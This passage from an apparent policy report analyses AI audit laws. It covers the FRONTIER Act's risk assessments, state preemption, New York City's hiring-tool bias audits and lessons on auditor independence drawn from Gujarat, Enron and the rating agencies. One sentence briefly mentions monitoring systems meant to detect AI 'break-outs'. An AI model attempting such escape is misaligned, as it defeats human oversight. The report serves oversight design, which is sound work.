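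The Under Secretary could also order an assessment at any time, to reproduce a finding, check that the company has made the corrections, or look into a significant change in risk. After an event like the Hugging Face breach, the government could order an assessment without waiting for the company to invite it or choose the dates. The clause doesn't specify whether a different IVO should do the work. A different one should do it when the purpose is to check an earlier finding, since the original IVO would otherwise be reviewing itself.

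### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, the test is

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a model's expected benefit is $40 billion a year and the catastrophe in question would cost $10 trillion (both figures are invented). The model passes if the yearly probability of catastrophe is below 0.4%. At 0.3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model passes. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails.

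No IVO can reliably tell 0.3% from 0.5%. As the previous section showed, 1,000 clean runs of an agent are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, and estimating how likely a failed run is to lead to a catastrophe takes many further guesses. The benefits are uncertain too. The company that forecasts them wants the model to pass, and a staff of security testers and biologists has no special skill in checking the forecast. If the company convinced the IVO that the benefits were $80 billion, the permitted probability of catastrophe would double to 0.8%.

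The test can also let a company skip cheap precautions. If a $100 million safeguard would cut the probability in this example from 0.3% to 0.1%, it would reduce the expected loss by $20 billion. But the model passes the test without it, and under the bill, the IVO is to recommend only corrections needed to reach the acceptable level. British workplace safety law would require such a safeguard, because employers must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

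Assessors have a reason to count benefits, since no frontier model has zero risk and an assessor who ignored benefits could never approve one. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but they have trial data on both, and the patients who bear most of the risk also stand to benefit. A catastrophe caused by AI could kill people who never used the model. How much risk to impose on them is a political question, and the bill lets a private firm decide it. The Under Secretary could take back much of that decision through the federal minimum requirements for assessments that the bill calls for. Those requirements could set a maximum tolerable probability for each kind of catastrophe, and the IVO would estimate whether the company stays below it. The estimates would still be rough, but a company could no longer justify a higher risk by forecasting higher sales.

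### A duty without a start date

The compliance audit starts on a fixed schedule, but the adequacy assessment starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take on a client, or 90 days after the developer qualifies as very large, whichever is later. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 December that year. If the first such licence were issued on 1 July 2028, a very large developer would have until 1 July 2029 to retain an IVO, and the first report could take another six months.

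The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. To grant one, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. A strict official could reject every applicant in good faith, because assessors can't guarantee how a developer behaves, and an official who disliked the law could also reject them all. The largest developers would then owe only the compliance audit.

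The opposite problem could arise if the first IVO were small. Suppose five companies are very large and the only licensed IVO can serve only one of them. The one-year period would begin for all five, and four might have no IVO to hire when it ended.

Fathom supports the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Waiting for that market to form is reasonable, since a deadline with no assessors available would lead either to many developers breaking the law or to assessors approving them without proper checks. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on how many IVOs hold licences and whether they can meet demand, but a fallback would be stronger. For example, if no IVO had a licence 18 months after enactment, federal testers at CAISSI could assess the largest developers until one was licensed, provided Congress gave them the staff.

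### Displacing state audit laws

The July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The word "new" makes this less certain than the sponsors suggest. If it means obligations that a state adds to the federal ones, Illinois' audit requirement would probably be preempted. If it means obligations adopted after the federal law, SB 315 would survive. A court would start from the text, so the sponsors' summary might not settle the question.

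If federal law displaced Illinois' audit duty, audits might not be required for a time, because the displacement clause has no delayed start and the federal compliance audit begins up to a year after enactment. If the federal law were enacted on 1 July 2027, Illinois could not begin its audits in January 2028, and developers could have until July 2028 to hire a federal compliance auditor. Displacement might also leave some developers with no required audit at all. One with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over 36 months would need an audit under SB 315 but would fall below the federal spending threshold.

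California's auditor laws have a better chance of surviving, because the clause protects developers from new obligations, while AB 1405 places its obligations on auditors. The federal bill also lets states set rules for their own purchases of AI. A state that lost its audit mandate could still refuse to buy models from developers that haven't been audited, which would give a large state some leverage.

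The sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. On a panel in December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA also warned that states could define AI products differently, Keith reports. CCIA estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA attributes to faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of auditing a few frontier developers. DLA Piper considers the three frontier laws very similar except for Illinois' audit. The patchwork argument is therefore fairly weak for frontier AI today, though it would be stronger if a dozen states each required their own yearly audit.

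Opponents want to keep states free to respond when Congress is slow. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against an earlier draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own frontier bill failed this year, told the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The July text has no expiry date, so his objection to a long freeze applies even more strongly to it. But he also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks that frontier audits address.

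Critics also object to what the states would get in exchange. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* faults the July bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could use the bill's public channel for incident reports, but that nothing in the bill would protect their jobs. Illinois does protect employees who raise safety concerns, and that protection might survive because retaliation is not among the subjects the federal clause reserves.

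The Trump administration has also tried to displace state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on the federal challenge to it, which suggests that a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law even without a judgment.

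Trahan's November outline would let state laws stand if they protect the public more than the federal law does, but someone would have to decide which laws qualify. For the company with $800 million in AI spending, Illinois' law is stricter, because the federal bill doesn't require that company to be audited. For a very large developer, the federal assessment every six months is stricter than Illinois' yearly audit. A court that compared the laws as a whole might reach a different answer from one that compared them company by company.

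If both laws applied, a developer could need two compliance audits on separate schedules. California's SB 813 limits such duplication by directing the state's agency to let companies reuse audits prepared under substantially similar requirements, after checking for gaps. A similar clause in the federal bill would address much of the industry's complaint about duplication while still allowing Illinois to require more.

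## Bias audits and the New York City experience

Illinois will not require its first frontier audits until 2028, so the best evidence on how compulsory AI audits work in practice comes from hiring software. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, reports that in July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. A bias audit tests whether a system's outcomes differ by characteristics such as sex or race. The city's law has a longer enforcement record than any other AI audit mandate, and most of that record is discouraging.

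### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. It puts no duties on the vendors that build most of these tools. An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. It does not have to offer them a human review unless another law requires one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

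The summary consists mainly of impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 60 of 400 women for interview. The selection rates are 0.25 and 0.15, so the impact ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation, though a ratio above 0.8 does not rule discrimination out.

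Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The employer in this example could publish its figure of 0.6 and keep using the tool. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure against the employer in court. The employer therefore has a reason to keep a bad result off its website.

Some tools score every applicant instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median, which can be misleading when an employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92, close to parity. If the employer then interviews the top 40 scorers, and these are 30 men and 10 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, which the published summary need not show.

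### How few employers published audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, Wright and colleagues counted 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice; 11 had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

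These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. More importantly, an employer with no posted audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

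The audits that employers published looked good, with nearly all of the 386 impact ratios above 0.8. Selective publication probably explains some of this. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

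Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) came to similar conclusions in a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public repository, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the two could be compared only by someone who had saved the first.

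Gerchick and colleagues' most serious finding is that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once missing data on applicants' sex or race is taken into account. Auditors usually leave out applicants who do not disclose this information. Suppose 600 applicants disclose their sex, and the tool selects 75 of 300 men and 66 of 300 women, for a ratio of 0.88. Another 400 applicants do not disclose theirs. If half of them are men, and the tool selects 65 of these men but only 35 of the women, the true totals are 140 of 500 men and 101 of 500 women, and the ratio falls to 0.72.

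### The same 32 companies, checked twice

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. A single company could account for several of the potential violations.

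The comparison probably understates the problem. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP drew the 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. Neither review could therefore find a company that used a covered tool but had not published an audit. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the main findings matches theirs.

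DCWP could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation on whether a tool fell under the law, but it did not do so consistently, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It also had a formal workbook for investigations that it did not use. An oversight body for frontier AI could similarly neglect available expertise if the law lets it consult another agency's experts but does not require it to.

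DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because it had barely looked for any.

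Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over DCWP in early 2026, after that response. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in a speech this autumn Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. These steps make stricter enforcement more likely, but it depends most on whether Levine reverses the refusal to look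 for violations without a complaint.

### Why enforcement failed

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. If an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and references 30%, the law applies. Changing the weights to 33%, 34% and 33% would probably take the tool outside the law, even though the same software would still help decide who gets the job.

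An applicant can't see those weights and may not know that the employer used a tool. Complaint-based enforcement therefore depends on the people least able to notice a violation. Even those who did complain had trouble reaching the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never got through to DCWP, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

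The low risk of detection also weakens the fines. One violation that continues for a year could cost an employer up to $547,500, but if the employer puts its chance of getting caught at 1 in 100, the expected fine is less than $5,500. Staying silent also keeps a bad ratio out of a discrimination lawsuit.

Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it allowed proactive enforcement. The Comptroller's reading fits the facts better, since DCWP reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

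A law could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short yearly statement of whether it uses an automated hiring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, why. The department could then check a random sample. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central repository and a standard format, which would have saved them most of the hundreds of hours they spent. Frontier AI laws similarly need to require developers to state when they have had no incidents to report, since a developer's silence is just as ambiguous.

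The law led a few employers to stop using AI hiring tools, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unknown whether this reduced discrimination, because the law does not require audits of the human recruiters who took over the work.

### From hiring tools to general-purpose models

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, points out that Local Law 144 leaves much to the auditor's discretion, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Each of these choices is harder for a general-purpose model than for a hiring tool, which has one task, a known pool of applicants and an outcome that an auditor can count.

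The auditor first has to choose a task. The auditor might give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and ask which person to interview. The result would apply to that kind of job and that instruction, and an employer might write a different instruction the next day. A model that treats CVs fairly may still give worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect.

Choosing which groups to compare is also difficult. Local Law 144 covers sex, race and ethnicity, using the categories that US employers already report to the federal government, but not age or disability. Auditors may omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues studied, this removed 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. A model with users in a hundred countries would need other categories, such as caste or religion, and its developer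 rarely knows which users belong to which group.

Auditing the system an employer uses, including its instructions and cut-off scores, makes more sense than certifying a model as unbiased in general. The employer's auditor would still need help from the developer. Under Local Law 144, auditors often cannot see the vendor's model or training data, and the vendor has no duty to give them access.

### Equal selection or equal errors

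An auditor also needs a definition of fairness. Local Law 144 compares selection rates across groups. Another common definition requires equal error rates, meaning that the tool rejects the same share of qualified people in each group and accepts the same share of unqualified people. If the groups contain different shares of qualified applicants, a tool cannot equalize both selection rates and error rates unless it accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

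Suppose a tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whichever group they belong to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 7 |
| Selection rate | 52% | 31% |

The error rates are identical, but the impact ratio for group B is 0.31 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.6. To select 52 people from group B, the employer would have to choose 21 more. Only six qualified applicants remain, so at least 15 of the 21 would be unqualified. The tool would then accept at least 22 of the 70 unqualified applicants in group B, or 31%, compared with 10% in group A.

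Better software cannot remove the conflict. Let q be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified applicants the tool selects, and f the share of unqualified applicants it selects. The group's selection rate is qt + (1 − q)f. If t and f are the same for both groups, the difference between their selection rates is

(q₁ − q₂) × (t − f)

This is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or if t equals f, in which case the tool selects unqualified people as readily as qualified ones.

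The weak point in this argument is that it relies on knowing who is qualified. Employers often judge this from past hiring decisions or performance ratings, which may themselves reflect discrimination. They also never learn how well the people they rejected would have done the job. The impact ratio compares selection rates, which can be calculated without either kind of information, so it gives regulators a practical warning. A low ratio should lead to an investigation of why the groups' selection rates differ, but the case for a fixed pass mark is weaker.

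### Political neutrality as a second meaning of bias

The Trump administration uses "bias" in a different sense from bias audits, which compare outcomes for groups of people. In July 2025 the president signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that must not distort a model's answers. Testing a model for neutrality involves comparing how it treats different political views.

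A tester could measure some of this by asking a model to argue for and against a higher minimum wage, then comparing how often it refuses and how good the arguments are. But the tester has to choose the topics and decide which views deserve equal treatment. On a factual question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, treating both sides alike would make the answer less true, so the order's two requirements can conflict.

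The two meanings of bias also lead to opposite complaints about the same model. Trump argues that state laws against algorithmic discrimination impose race- and sex-conscious mandates on AI developers, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). The table above gives this objection some force against a law that required equal selection rates regardless of cause, but the objection has little force against Local Law 144, which requires only measurement and publication. An employer can also sometimes raise a low ratio without considering anyone's race, such as by dropping a criterion that does not predict performance.

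An oversight body asked to test both hiring outcomes and political neutrality should keep the two tests separate and publish its methods for each. Testers can count hiring outcomes, but how they judge neutrality depends partly on where they think the political centre lies.

### Colorado's retreat from anti-discrimination duties

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. It never took effect. X.AI sued to block it in April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty of care, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

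Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, focuses on the person affected by a decision. A company must disclose when an automated tool will materially influence a decision and explain a bad outcome within 30 days. It must also offer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer review by a person with authority to overrule the tool. Developers must give the companies that use their tools information about training data, limitations and proper use. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation (National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026)).

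These duties apply from 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed on 20 November in *A view from DC*. Enforcement may start later because a federal court order, requested by both sides, bars the attorney general from bringing cases for a set period. His office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the office and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around.

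Explanations and human review help individuals, but they reveal little about patterns across applicants. A woman rejected by the tool in the first example might learn which data it used and still not know that it selected men at a much higher rate. From October 2027, Connecticut's SB 5 will likewise require employers to disclose automated tools but not to audit them for bias, though evidence of anti-bias testing may count in discrimination cases. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it does not require a bias audit to detect one. New York City requires the audit but does not bar employers from using a tool because of the result. A law that combined Illinois' prohibition with New York City's audit requirement would be stronger than either.

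### Catastrophic and everyday harms

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, worries that frontier oversight will neglect discrimination. A September paper co-written by Miranda Bogen, director of its AI Governance Lab, points out that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss civil rights harms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

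The laws described so far can miss discrimination spread across many employers. Suppose thousands of employers use the same frontier model to screen CVs, and it wrongly rejects 200,000 qualified people from one ethnic group over a year. Nobody dies and no single incident stands out, so the developer would not have to file a critical safety incident report with California. Under the FRONTIER Act, the adequacy assessment would concern catastrophic risk, and a compliance auditor would examine the problem only if the developer's own framework covered it.

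The opposing argument is that one body cannot do both jobs well. Safety audits examine a handful of developers, often using secret material, and need experts in cybersecurity and biology. Bias audits examine thousands of employers, depend on publication, and need statisticians and discrimination lawyers. New York's experience supports this. DCWP also polices subscription traps and hidden fees, and cited limited resources when it defended waiting for complaints about hiring tools.

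But dividing the work protects people only if the other body does its share. Federal discrimination law still covers automated hiring, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces it, withdrew its AI guidance in 2025, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes. A frontier oversight body could remain specialised and still help if its statute required it to pass evidence of discrimination to federal and state civil rights agencies. Its auditors may see tests and training records that an employer's bias auditor cannot get. State agencies would need that evidence too, because a federal agency that has lost interest in the subject might do nothing with it.

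## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they audit

New York City's hiring law, Illinois' frontier law and the FRONTIER Act all let a company hire its own auditor. An auditor is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in its findings can reward or punish it for them. That depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays it, who can dismiss it, who else it works for, where its staff came from and who is liable for its mistakes.

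An auditor can be independent in some of these respects and dependent in others. A nonprofit funded by donations has no fee to lose, but it needs access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might lose them that access. Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Even a scrupulously honest Accenture team would therefore work for a firm that earns more when Anthropic sells more.

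### Why a company-paid auditor might go easy

Critics of company-paid audits argue that auditors want repeat business, that companies prefer mild reports, and that outsiders can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. If all three claims are true, strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones without earning more trust from the public.

Companies don't always punish evaluators for criticism. In 2026, METR publicly faulted Anthropic's evidence on automated research, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. But this example involves only one company, at a time when the whole industry was under pressure to let evaluators in.

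The threat of exposure can also keep an auditor honest, depending on how many clients it has. Suppose an auditor has n clients of equal value. An honest report on one of them loses that client, while a lenient report keeps the client but, if a regulator exposes it, costs the auditor all n. If p is the probability of exposure, honesty pays when

p > 1/n

If each honest report lost an auditor one client, and being caught in a dishonest one lost it all of them, an auditor with 20 equally valuable clients would be better off being honest when the chance of exposure was above 5%. With two clients, the chance would have to be above 50%. Real auditors don't lose a client with every honest report, so these thresholds are too high, but auditors with fewer clients still need more checking.

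### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 it has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory hires and pays. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, required its teams to renew their certification every two years, and allowed the regulator to decertify a firm for inaccurate reports.

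These safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the state regulator to put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings (back-checks). In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter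 35,000.

Near the end, the same colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%.

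Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new system, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors signing up.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extreme readings at plants under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give good reasons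 to think the extreme readings were genuine.

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because without random assignment a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor, and without back-checks it could secretly pay its assigned auditor.

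Even under the old system, some auditors did good work. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants with high-quality auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, and suggests that these auditors used their reputations to protect selected clients from scrutiny. So the regulator could apparently see some differences in quality, but an auditor's good reputation did not necessarily lead to stricter enforcement.

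Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines ended negotiation over fees and introduced random checks by independent technical staff.

### Arthur Andersen and the rating agencies

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. When Carl Bass, a partner in Andersen's technical standards group, objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron collapsed in December 2001 and Andersen the next year.

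Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, so the formula above would predict an honest audit. But Enron mattered far more than any other client to the career of the Houston partner who ran its account. Rules based only on a client's share of the whole firm's revenue don't account for this. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client typically counts as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, and Enron's share was far below that.

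Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers audit firms, inspects their work and fines them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still pay their auditors. Inspections make poor audits more likely to be caught but do not prevent them all. In 2023, PCAOB staff found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined, though they deliberately pick many risky ones.

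Credit-rating agencies show how clients can shop for an opinion. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank could show a deal to several agencies and give the main fee only to the one whose rating it used. A few banks supplied much of this work, so an agency that displeased one could lose a lot of business. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of one agency by Griffin and Tang. It found that the team that monitored securities internally judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with issuers, but the agency sold the second team's opinion. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general made issuers pay upfront, which weakened the link between the fee and the rating, but issuers still chose the agency.

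### Few clients, few auditors and no agreed measurement

Auditors of frontier AI would have even fewer potential clients than the rating agencies had. If one IVO assessed five very large developers for equal fees and had no other income, each would provide 20% of its revenue, which is above the usual limit. To stay below 10%, the IVO would need more than ten equal clients or a lot of other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit for this reason, but raising the limit would not make the IVO less dependent on each client.

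Auditors are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier safety employ only a few hundred people full-time. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were available, so a plant could not easily guess which one it would get. A developer that faced a random choice between two IVOs could build close relationships with both. Many of the experts also own shares in frontier companies, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

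Measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to apply to AI. In Gujarat, a back-checker measured the same chimney with the same instrument, usually within a couple of weeks. An AI developer may have changed the model by then, and two honest assessors can reach different results because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. Paying assessors a bonus for agreeing might only teach them to copy each other.

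A second team can still check parts of an AI audit by rerunning a sample of tests on a saved copy of the model, or by tracing a sample of the auditor's statements to the logs behind them. For matters of judgement, a regulator could give the same evidence to two assessors without telling either what the other concluded. A single disagreement would prove little, but an assessor that was more lenient than its counterparts in nine cases out of ten would deserve an investigation.

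### Conflict-of-interest clauses

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It also bars the developer from making the payment, or its size, depend on the audit's results. These rules would stop the kind of shopping that banks did with rating agencies, but a developer could still pay one auditor a fixed $3 million this year and quietly hire a more lenient one next year. The auditor's main incentive would therefore be to win the next contract.

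These bans apply only to compliance auditors. For IVOs, which make the more consequential judgement, the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. The bill's section on IVOs does not limit when a developer may replace one. A fixed term of perhaps four years, with dismissal only for reasons the Under Secretary accepts, would remove much of the developer's leverage without changing who pays. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, published in *Accounting Today*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without "truly independent verification".

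The bill would at least produce evidence about the problem. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report would also cover how independent IVOs are and what threatens their independence, and every compliance auditor would have to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest.

California's AB 1405 has a more specific rule about staff. As Mondaq describes it, an auditor may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. For example, an engineer who designed a developer's biology tests and left in January 2029 to join an audit firm could not help audit those tests until January 2030. A colleague who worked on billing and made the same move could start at once. The waiting period does not address shares that the engineer still owns, but a separate clause bars audits where a financial or other interest would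 reasonably be expected to impair objectivity.

The 12-month rule covers people who move from the company to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period in the other direction too, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company next year has at least as much reason to be lenient as a former employee. Experts are so scarce that long waiting periods would make audits harder to staff, so the paper would let recent employees work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such tie.

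AB 1405 also forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work, so a firm that wrote a developer's safety framework can't audit it. Embedded evaluators are a harder case, because someone who works in the company's office and suggests a better monitoring system may later have to judge that system. The FRONTIER Act's assessments create a milder form of this conflict, since the IVO recommends corrections and then gives an opinion on whether the company's response is adequate. To limit the problem, an IVO could specify the result it wants, such as detecting 99% of attempted break-outs in testing, and leave the design to the company.

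Mondaq reports that California's law treats licensed accountants as meeting certain independence and reporting requirements if they are in good standing with the state's accountancy board. This avoids duplicate rules, but accounting rules were developed for financial statements, and an accounting firm may also sell AI consulting built on the models it audits.

### Losing a licence

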